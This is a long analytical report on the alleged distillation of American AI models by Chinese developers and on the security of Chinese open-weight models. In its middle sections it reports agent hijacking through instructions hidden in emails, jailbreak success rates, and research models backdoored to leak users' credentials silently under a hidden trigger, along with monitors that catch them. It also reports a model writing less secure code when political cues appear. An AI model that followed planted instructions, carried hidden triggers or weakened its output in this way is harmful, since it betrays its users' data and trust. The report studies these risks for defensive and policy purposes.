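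The student's developer can repair this damage with further safety training. DeepSeek gave R1 such training, using 106,000 labelled examples, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes no record of it for the smaller models distilled from R1. DeepSeek owned both R1 and the smaller models, so the missing step was not a result of unauthorised copying.

Anthropic's warning is therefore right that safeguards may not survive, but distillation is only part of the reason. A developer that builds a model without a teacher also has to add its own safeguards, and may choose not to. Distillation makes the danger worse mainly by giving a developer that doesn't add safeguards a more capable model sooner. If a developer publishes the weights, others can easily remove even well-copied refusals.

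### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from text that seems unrelated to them, an effect they called "subliminal learning". For example, when a teacher with a particular preference writes sequences of numbers, a student trained on those numbers comes to share the preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits can also shift.

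This makes it hard to check training data by reading it. In *The Balloon Effect* (2026), the trait was a preference between ravens and snails. Removing an obvious statistical trace of the preference from the numbers did not measurably reduce the transfer. Banning a much wider set of features from the numbers cut the transfer to 26% of its original strength.

The effect seems to depend on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) studied this with small networks that recognise digits. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no assigned meaning. The student learned to match the three spare outputs using only random noise as input, and the researchers then tested whether it could recognise digits. They attribute the transfer of this ability to the shared starting weights, which give both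 networks the same internal layout, so changes that help the student match the spare outputs also move it towards the teacher's other abilities.

A Chinese developer that trains its own base model on Claude's answers does not start from Claude's weights, so hidden transfer should be weak. Hidden transfer therefore gives little reason to expect the student model to inherit Claude's safeguards or its hidden flaws. The risk of hidden transfer is greater when a company distils one version of its model into another, or when developers who start from the same open-weight model train on each other's outputs.

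## Do the accusations of copying against Chinese companies hold up?

There is strong evidence, including Chinese researchers' own papers, that Chinese developers have trained models on the answers of American ones. But the accusers also claim that this copying broke contracts or laws, explains most of China's progress in AI, and endangers security. Those claims need separate evidence, and some have much less of it.

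### The accusations in order

OpenAI and Google both made accusations on 12 February 2026. In a memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American labs. It said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had disguised where their requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models automatically. Bloomberg reviewed the memo, and Taipei Times (2026) reported on it. OpenAI had suspected DeepSeek since early 2025, when it opened an investigation with Microsoft.

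Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Google's Gemini model reveal its full reasoning. Google blamed such attempts on private companies and researchers around the world, but named no company or country.

When Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax on 23 February, it also explained how it had traced the 16 million exchanges to them:

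| Company | Exchanges | Basis for naming the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods; data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Data attached to the requests, the servers involved, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

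Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought it through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and hid who was sending them.

The US government joined the accusations on 23 April. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House's science policy director, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo blaming mostly China-based actors. The State Department also sent its diplomats a cable asking them to raise the issue with other governments. According to TechRadar, the cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

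Anthropic made its largest accusation in a letter to two senators on 10 June. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic had attributed fewer exchanges to the other three companies combined.

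On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI added StepFun and Z.ai to these four companies and listed American models that the companies had used. For example, the agencies said Moonshot AI had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, published a report in October. Its online companion, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, adds Anthropic's figures up to a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and notes that the figures are "not independently verified". In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

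### Convenient dates

Several of these accusations came at times that suited the companies making them. OpenAI wrote its memo within weeks of President Trump deciding to let Nvidia sell more powerful chips to China. Anthropic used its February post to argue for chip controls and sent its June letter before a Senate hearing on AI. It was also preparing to go public at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion, according to *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

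But Anthropic sent its letter five days after the alleged Alibaba campaign ended, so it might have sent the letter then even without a hearing. The accusation could also hurt Anthropic. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told Osmonbekov that investors might see Alibaba's copying as proof of Claude's strategic value, but that doubts about Anthropic's future profits would probably matter more.

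The US government had a diplomatic reason not to accuse Chinese companies of copying. Kratsios sent his memo shortly before Trump was due to visit Beijing, and Axios noted that it could complicate the trip. Freifeld reported that the Commerce Department was holding off on blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid more tension with China. The accusation is somewhat more credible because the government risked diplomatic trouble by making it, although officials who wanted a harder line on China may have welcomed that trouble.

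### Four claims

| Claim | Support | Evidence that does not come from the accusers | What remains unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies trained on American models' answers | Strong for the practice, moderate for the counts | Chinese research papers | Request logs and account records |
| This broke terms of use or laws | Strong for terms, unsettled for laws | The terms themselves; Toner's testimony | Proof of what each account did |
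| It explains most of the companies' progress | Weak | None that measures it | Chinese training data; a comparison with and without copying |
| It endangers security | Plausible, but of unknown size | Papers by military-linked researchers | Tests that trace a dangerous ability to copied answers |

### Did it happen?

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported training a version of Alibaba's Qwen on answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They selected about 5,000 answers and had another OpenAI model translate them, which gave them 10,750 training examples. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. AsiaOne describes both papers. Neither group had reason to help American accusers, and Alibaba's researchers described the practice more than a year before Anthropic complained about the company.

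But these papers involve OpenAI's models, and the university's paper involves only thousands of answers. They make it easier to believe that Alibaba would also train on Claude's answers, though they don't confirm that it collected 28.8 million of them.

The counts depend on Anthropic's records. Its methods are sensible, and if the data attached to a request matches a senior employee's profile, that is hard to explain innocently. But Anthropic's post contains only its conclusions and one approximate example of a prompt, without the logs others would need to check them, even though Anthropic wrote that it was publishing the post "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". Anthropic has good reasons to keep the logs private, since publishing them could expose other customers and show distillers how to avoid detection. It could still let an outside auditor inspect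 them under a confidentiality agreement. Toner suggests this kind of arrangement for checking what AI companies say about the risks of their models.

An auditor would need to check how Anthropic linked the accounts. The Alibaba figures average about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so the accounts look suspicious mainly as a group. Anthropic also says that one reseller network mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, but the published evidence doesn't show how Anthropic told them apart. If a fifth of the 28.8 million exchanges came from such customers, Alibaba's share would fall to about 23 million, which would still be a lot.

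Some of the exchanges may also have been ordinary work. The three agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and improve its own software. Anthropic reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A company collecting training data would do this, but programmers who wanted the best tool might too. Anthropic's better evidence is its report of large numbers of similar prompts concentrated on a few abilities.

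### Do the accusers confirm each other?

OpenAI and Anthropic each accused DeepSeek based on activity on their own services. Just Security treats OpenAI's account as corroborating the pattern Anthropic found, and a second account does make a simple mistake by one company less likely. But the two accounts are not fully independent, because OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the same Chinese companies and, according to Toner, American AI companies already share some information about distillation attempts.

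Google's report is weaker evidence than people have claimed, because it does not attribute distillation to any Chinese company. In testimony to a House committee, Yusuf Mahmood listed Google among the companies that had accused Chinese developers, and Toner counted it among those that had detected Chinese distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), acknowledges that Google did not identify anyone, but later includes Google's report among those that attribute campaigns "to particular Chinese entities with high confidence".

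The three security agencies could provide much better corroboration, because they may have intelligence that the companies lack. But they did not publish the evidence behind their lists for DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and one of the few details that outsiders can check is wrong. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until that September, months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have confused early campaigns with later ones, since DeepSeek kept updating its models. The error is a reason not to rely on the details of the lists, but it doesn't refute the accusation.

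The list for Moonshot AI also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, so using it would not have required fraudulent accounts.

### How China replied

Moonshot AI denied building Kimi K3 through distillation and credited its own innovations, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the agencies' allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

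Moonshot AI's denial is as hard to check as the accusation. The company published Kimi K3's weights, but they don't show which texts it trained the model on. Kimi K3 could contain real innovations, as the company says, and still have learned from Claude. The other companies' silence is a little suspicious, because a company with a clear answer would usually want to give it. However, a company that fears sanctions or a lawsuit may stay silent on its lawyers' advice.

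Chinese officials have not denied that Chinese companies distil. In July, US Commerce Department officials raised the issue at a meeting in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments.

The agencies say the campaigns went ahead "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web points out that this is a hedged claim about awareness and does not accuse the government of directing anything. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not tell companies to distil American models. Toner told senators that investigators should find out whether the companies were coordinating, with or without the government's help. CNAS sees the similar methods of the three companies in Anthropic's February post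 as a sign of possible coordination, but the methods may be similar because the companies bought access from the same kind of reseller.

### Did it break contracts or laws?

If the named companies did what Anthropic describes, they broke its terms. Anthropic forbids customers from training competing models on Claude's answers without permission, and it does not sell access in China. OpenAI has a similar rule with some exceptions. But not every Chinese paper that mentions an American model is evidence of a breach. Toner says people in the field largely accept distillation as legitimate when it is done by academics who are not building a commercial rival.

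Reports of the accusations often confuse breaking a contract with breaking a law. Anthropic's February post alleged violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions, but Lichtenberg reported this as an allegation that the companies had "violated corporate law". The three agencies wrote about violations of terms of use, but CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* described an effort to "illegally distill" the models.

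Google calls unauthorised distillation a form of intellectual property theft, which might be right in some cases. Toner says distillation could count as taking trade secrets by improper means if it lets a company recreate a competitor's training data. Lying to open an account may also be unlawful, whatever the account is for. But the accusers can't rely much on export law at present. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told Osmonbekov that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model".

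Toner mentions a case with firmer proof of theft. In January 2026 Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, was found guilty of taking large amounts of confidential material, much of it about the company's AI chips. Prosecutors had to prove what he took, and his lawyers could challenge the evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI made their accusations in a blog post and in letters to Congress, where the accused companies had no such opportunity.

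### The charge of double standards

American AI companies trained their own models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without asking. CyberScoop notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing them over it. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had used pirated copies of their books. When Google described distillation as theft, Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) called this a "somewhat loaded" position.

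This criticism weakens the accusers' moral complaint, but it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek or Alibaba collected Claude's answers. If a company may train on a novelist's work without her permission, it needs to explain why a competitor may not train on its model's answers. One possible explanation is that customers agree to terms when they open an account, whereas a company that copies a public web page may never have agreed to any. Using fake accounts is also deceptive. But authors whose books were pirated have a similar complaint, since nobody offered those copies for training either.

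China's government also says that American firms distil Chinese models. That may be true, but licences would often allow it. Under GLM-5.2's permissive licence, for example, an American company could train on the model's answers without deceiving anyone. The conduct would be comparable to what Chinese companies are accused of if an American company had used false accounts to distil a closed Chinese model, but the Chinese replies reported so far give no example of this.

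### Does copying explain most of the progress?

The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development, and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the scale of the campaigns is weak evidence of how much the companies gained. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. These three people spoke anonymously, and none offered a measurement.

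Toner gave the most careful assessment. On 22 April she told a Senate committee hearing titled "Stealth Stealing" that there was strong evidence of distillation, which clearly gave Chinese companies a boost. But she thought several other factors, legitimate and illegitimate, were at least as important, and that public information did not show how significant distillation was. She warned against making policy on the assumption that Chinese advances come only from theft. Anthropic's later accusation against Alibaba increased the known volume of copying but did not show what the copied answers contributed.

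CNAS argues that these companies are too competent to have spent so much effort on distillation if it did not work. This is a good reason to think that distillation helps, but it doesn't show that distillation is the main cause of their progress, because a company will also pursue a small advantage if it is worth the effort.

Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens of examples. CNAS also writes that the 150 to 400 billion tokens in Anthropic's February accusation would exceed this "by orders of magnitude", even divided among the three companies. An equal share would be about 8 to 21 times as large, or roughly one order of magnitude. But the shares were far from equal, and on the same assumptions about the length of an exchange, DeepSeek collected 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than it used to fine-tune R1.

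Some Chinese researchers worry about dependence. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work. These remarks carry weight because they criticize the speakers' own side, but they are opinions about the industry, not measurements of any particular model.

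A lack of good training data is a plausible motive for distillation. CNAS points out that China has fewer companies that sell expert-written data. The newsletter Interconnected also blamed a shortage of data, but argued that only some Chinese labs distil for this reason and that large technology companies need distillation much less. It noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the large companies. Anthropic's later accusation against Alibaba, if correct, weakens the argument about large companies.

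The timing of China's progress doesn't settle the question either. Using Epoch AI's general index, SCSP estimated that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. The agencies say the campaigns began in late 2024, so some of the narrowing probably came before them, and the gap widened while they were under way. But it might have widened more without distillation, or earlier copying might have gone unnoticed. SCSP itself warns that convergence does not establish causation.

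The strengths and weaknesses of Chinese models are equally ambiguous evidence. CNAS notes that these models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles. That could be because science and programming skills are easier to copy, or because Chinese companies put their limited resources into the most profitable skills. CNAS says a direct test would require training one model with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require material that outsiders cannot get.

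### From a broken contract to a national danger

Lawfare reports that Anthropic's letter about Alibaba made several complaints. One was that distillation turns American investment into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors". That would cost Anthropic and its investors money, but it wouldn't necessarily make anyone less safe. Anthropic also said the campaign would help the Chinese military and let Chinese companies reach the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview sooner.

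Copying creates a security danger in this way only if the answers give the student model a dangerous ability it would otherwise have lacked or gained later, and someone then uses that ability to do harm. Anthropic says the three companies in its February post targeted reasoning, the use of software tools, and programming. These abilities are all useful for hacking, so the first condition is plausible. But the companies are very unlikely to have copied Mythos Preview's abilities directly, because that model was not on general sale.

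Events since the letter fit Anthropic's forecast. Eleven weeks later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which was roughly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. The three agencies say that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. However, Z.ai had also trained GLM-5.3 by having it practise finding vulnerabilities, and nobody has published an estimate of how much the copied answers added. If the copied answers let Z.ai release the model a month sooner, the added danger would be one month of earlier attacks, minus whatever defenders gained from having the model sooner.

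The warning that copied models lose their safeguards is partly right, but it comes mostly from companies that sell closed models. For example, an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, wrote *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

Evidence of military use is more independent. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, including research compiled by the Jamestown Foundation, and found that military-linked researchers had trained models on the outputs of American models. In one case, researchers from a unit of the Chinese army had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to create training data for a system that monitors social media.

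These papers prove that some of the people Anthropic worries about do use American models in this way. But GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku are old, weak models by 2026 standards, and open-weight models could now do the same jobs without anyone breaking a contract. Some of the other examples may not involve American models. Reuters describes military researchers who used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so it would fit on a drone, but doesn't say that the larger model was American.

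The companies accused of the most copying are not always the ones with the clearest links to the state. SCSP found documented state use of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot AI. In Anthropic's February accusation, DeepSeek had the fewest exchanges with Claude and MiniMax the most. To show that distillation strengthened the Chinese military, someone would have to trace a particular ability from Claude's answers to a finished model and then to a military system. Google, which benefits from reassuring its customers, says the risk from distillation falls mainly on model developers and service providers, and not typically on average users.

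## Are Chinese open-weight models unsafe for the businesses that use them?

Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of the largest campaign of copying Claude, also makes the models that Airbnb uses for customer support. Whether Alibaba copied Claude makes little difference to Airbnb's customers. But critics also say that Chinese models put the businesses that use them at risk, often without separating four claims: that data leaks to China, that the models hide hostile behaviour, that they have weak security or a political slant, and that their users come to depend on a foreign supplier.

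Which of these apply depends largely on where the model runs.

| Claim | Service hosted in China | Weights run on one's own or rented machines |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaks to China | Prompts go to servers there | Only if the model or the software around it can send data out |
| Hidden hostile behaviour | Possible, and the developer can change the model at any time | Possible, but limited by what the model can reach |
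| Weak security or slant | Applies | Mostly applies, though users can retrain the model or add protections |
| Dependence | The supplier can cut off access | The copy keeps working, but new versions may not come |

### Where the data goes

A business that uses DeepSeek's app or API sends its prompts to China. In 2025 the House committee on China called the company's website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering on Americans' private data", CyberScoop reported. Security researchers also found an exposed DeepSeek database and flaws in the company's iPhone app, according to VentureBeat. A company that only downloads the weights avoids all of these problems.

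*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that a model on a machine without a network connection cannot "phone home", even if someone trained it to. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford invites sceptics to run the weights locally and check that no data leaves their computer. That test is fair for a model that only answers questions. But many businesses now use models as agents, connected to email, files and the web, and an agent with those connections can send data out.

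Airbnb told House investigators that it runs its Qwen models on American servers. The committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

The most cited evidence of weak security is a September 2025 evaluation by CAISI, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. It ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's API, so the results apply to businesses that host the models. The table combines figures from NIST and from Ticong (2025), *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

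| Test | DeepSeek | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent tries to steal two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Model answers overtly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Answers repeat misleading Chinese government narratives, in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| The same, in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents based on leading American models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

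Hijacking is a bigger worry for most businesses than jailbreaking, because an outsider can do it even when the company's own staff do nothing wrong. The American models weren't safe either. If ten hijacking attempts each had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one would succeed about a third of the time. At 37% each, at least one almost certainly would. A business should therefore limit what any agent can do with the company's passwords, whichever country the model comes from.

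### Was the comparison fair?

Hartford calls the evaluation a "political hit piece". He says CAISI blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app and its weights, relied partly on private benchmarks that outsiders can't repeat, left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, and never tested American models for American bias. He is right that nothing in the results shows DeepSeek's weights sending data to China. His criticism about open models is only partly right, because CAISI did include gpt-oss. But its headline figure for hijacking compares DeepSeek with "frontier" American models, which is less useful to a business that has decided to host its own model and is choosing which one.

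Both sides have a stake in the result. Hartford makes uncensored open models. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced its findings as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Anyone can check the hijacking scores without trusting either side, by downloading R1-0528 and attacking it.

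The finding on price deserves less weight. CAISI reported that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, CAISI chose a smaller American model to match DeepSeek's performance and acknowledged the limits of the comparison. A year later, the House committees worried that Chinese models were too cheap for American companies to resist.

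Some people also overgeneralized the security results to every Chinese model. One reaction in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) was that "PRC models are easier to subvert", although CAISI had tested only DeepSeek's. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, none of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks it tried ever succeeded. CAISI also used an automated system to design attacks for each model. These succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against closed American models, but later than against the other open-weight models. This result is easy to believe because it was unwelcome to CAISI, whose job includes showing that American AI leads.

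### Political slant

DeepSeek's slant appeared when CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so at least some of it must come from the model itself. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It identifies a pattern of internal activity in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that it links to alignment with the Chinese government, and measures how strengthening and weakening that pattern affects answers to 30 questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan.

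But the slant can vary with the company that hosts the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on topics that are sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed consistently from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but answers from the version hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. Amazon's setup may have changed the model's behaviour. A business should test the version it will use, in the languages its customers speak.

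A model's political slant can vary a good deal with the language of the prompt. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot AI's model agreed with about 26% of Chinese government talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In English it was less slanted than the older R1-0528, which seems to conflict with the claim by CNAS (2026) that ideological alignment is "deepening with every new model". A slant on Taiwan may never come up for an American company that summarises refund requests, but it would matter much more to a news site or a school.

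### Political words and insecure code

A slant could also do damage where nobody would look for it. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code for 50 tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as "run by the Falun Gong" or "based in Tibet". It tried 121 combinations of these details and repeated each prompt five times, for 30,250 answers.

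Without the added details, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code, close to the 16% that Lawfare reports for a Western open model. When R1 was told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. CrowdStrike rounded this relative increase of about 43% up to "almost 50%".

That example probably exaggerates the effect, because it seems to be the highest of the 121 results and each combination had only 250 answers. If the answers were independent and the details made no difference, the highest result would still probably be about six points above the average by chance, compared with the eight-point increase here. CrowdStrike's finding that several politically sensitive details had statistically significant effects is better evidence than the largest increase. An AI model graded the code, and it agreed with a human about whether code was vulnerable in 91%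 of the 85 answers they both checked. Its mistakes would bias the comparison only if political words also affected its grades.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, often after working out a detailed plan. The refusals would be an obvious nuisance to a customer, but the customer might not notice that a login page was less secure.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code, although VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" its compliance with Chinese law. CrowdStrike suggested that training on government-approved values might have taught R1 to associate these groups with something bad, and that this association affected the code it wrote. CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits from alarm, so its doubt that DeepSeek acted maliciously is more credible than its headline.

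The bias was often stronger in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. A company that bans Chinese base models could still get the same bias from an American base model trained on R1's answers.

### Planted behaviour

A developer could also plant hostile behaviour in a model. In testimony to a House committee, Tim Fist warned about agents built on DeepSeek and cited Anthropic research showing that developers can train models to behave normally until some condition is met. For *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3 that passed ordinary benchmarks but leaked users' credentials under a hidden condition without mentioning it. A separate monitor that checked each action before it ran caught every leak and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate actions, but the researchers tested it against only one kind of leak.

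These experiments show that benchmark scores can't rule out planted behaviour. The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiments aren't evidence that Alibaba planted any. Nobody appears to have published evidence of a deliberate backdoor in a model that a Chinese developer released. Hartford emphasises that CAISI reported none, but CAISI's published findings describe tests of how models respond to attacks, and those tests could easily miss behaviour triggered by a hidden condition.

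It is still modestly reassuring that no one has found a backdoor. Many people have downloaded and studied these models, and a developer can't take back those copies, which would be evidence if someone found a backdoor later. But a backdoor triggered by a condition that almost never occurs could go undetected for years. Matsuoka adds that anyone who fine-tunes, compresses or repackages a model could plant something in it, so an altered copy of an American model from an unknown source may be riskier than the original Qwen. Monitoring an agent's actions helps whether the backdoor came from the original developer or from someone who altered the model.

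### How the House committees investigated

The House committees on homeland security and on China began a joint investigation in April 2026 by sending letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They added the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The House Homeland Security Committee says the investigators also held closed-door meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics, received classified briefings, and consulted "frontier AI developers". Some of those developers presumably compete with the Chinese ones. The two Republican chairmen released the results on 20 November, with a classified annex that outsiders can't check.

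The committees describe their three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The case studies are good evidence that large companies use these models for real work:

- **Airbnb** uses Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
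- **DoorDash** has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. That is a low bar, since 25 models at the minimum would cost only $125,000 in total.
- **Anysphere** built Composer 2, its flagship model, on one from Moonshot AI. The public found out only when an independent developer recognised it.

Chinese models also made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one person may download a model many times for a test, and a single download can serve all of Airbnb's customers. Spending is no better a measure, because Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing.

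The committees attribute the use of Chinese models to price, flexibility and a lack of American alternatives. In the ranking they used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. They also say that Beijing deliberately uses cheap models to create dependence, with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing, and they quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who favour "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a similar effect, in which wide use helps developers improve their models, which attracts more users. But a single state plan can't explain everything, because Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, found that the companies behind these models vary widely, make money in different ways and have uncertain prospects.

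Some of the report's evidence concerns other dangers. The committees describe a Chinese military tender that required DeepSeek, and recent hacks of South Korean banks by an attacker who reportedly used a DeepSeek model. Neither makes the model more dangerous to Airbnb. The banks would have been just as exposed if they had never used Chinese AI.

### Is this Huawei again?

The chairmen compare these models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies kept buying after a House committee warned against it in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" the equipment. The chairmen also mention DJI, whose cheap drones became common among police, farmers and power companies before the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025.

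The comparison is strongest on how the products spread. All of them were cheap and good enough, and buyers had little reason to consider a national risk that they wouldn't bear alone. The chairmen add that models are harder to trace than equipment because companies can adapt and rename them, and Composer 2 is evidence for this.

The comparison with phone networks is weaker if the supplier becomes unfriendly. A phone network needs spare parts and software updates from its manufacturer, which may also have remote access for maintenance. Downloaded weights keep working without any of this, even if Alibaba goes bankrupt or Beijing bans exports. In that respect they are safer than a closed American service, which can cut off access, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June.

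Replacing a model can also be much easier than replacing radio towers. DoorDash said it could switch models almost immediately for most of its uses, although replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months. Companies that have fine-tuned a model would have to repeat that work on the replacement and test it.

A supplier can withhold the next version of its model. The committees note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, also expects China's most powerful models to stop being free to download. Businesses would then be left with models that slowly fall behind. By Raschka's December estimates, the best American open-weight model was about three months further behind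 the closed frontier than Moonshot AI's. Switching to it would therefore set a business back by roughly three months of progress and might cost more money, which is a real setback but far less disruptive than "rip and replace".

### Who would gain from restrictions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably win some of the customers who had to give up Chinese models. American developers of open-weight models would win others, and might get public money, since the committees want a national effort to build an alternative. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere would have to pay to switch models. American cloud companies would lose the fees they earn from hosting Chinese models, and American firms that sell training data to Chinese labs might lose sales, which a Forbes estimate cited by the committees puts at about $500 million a year.

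In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says companies will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money. Airbnb's decision to keep its models on American servers suggests he is overstating this. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes industry experts who called the lawmakers' inquiry political and said it would raise costs for American companies. They may be right about the costs, but that doesn't answer the questions about security.

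DoorDash has an interest in reassuring lawmakers, so its claim that it could drop most Chinese models almost immediately needs testing. Its admission that replacing one of them could take six months is easier to believe.

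## Do the claims made for and against export controls stand up?

DoorDash needs no permission to download a Chinese model, but Nvidia needs a US government licence to sell a Chinese developer the advanced chips used to train one. The United States first restricted these sales in October 2022. Since then, people have cited strong Chinese models both as proof that the restrictions have failed and as a reason to tighten them.

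### What the controls cover in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

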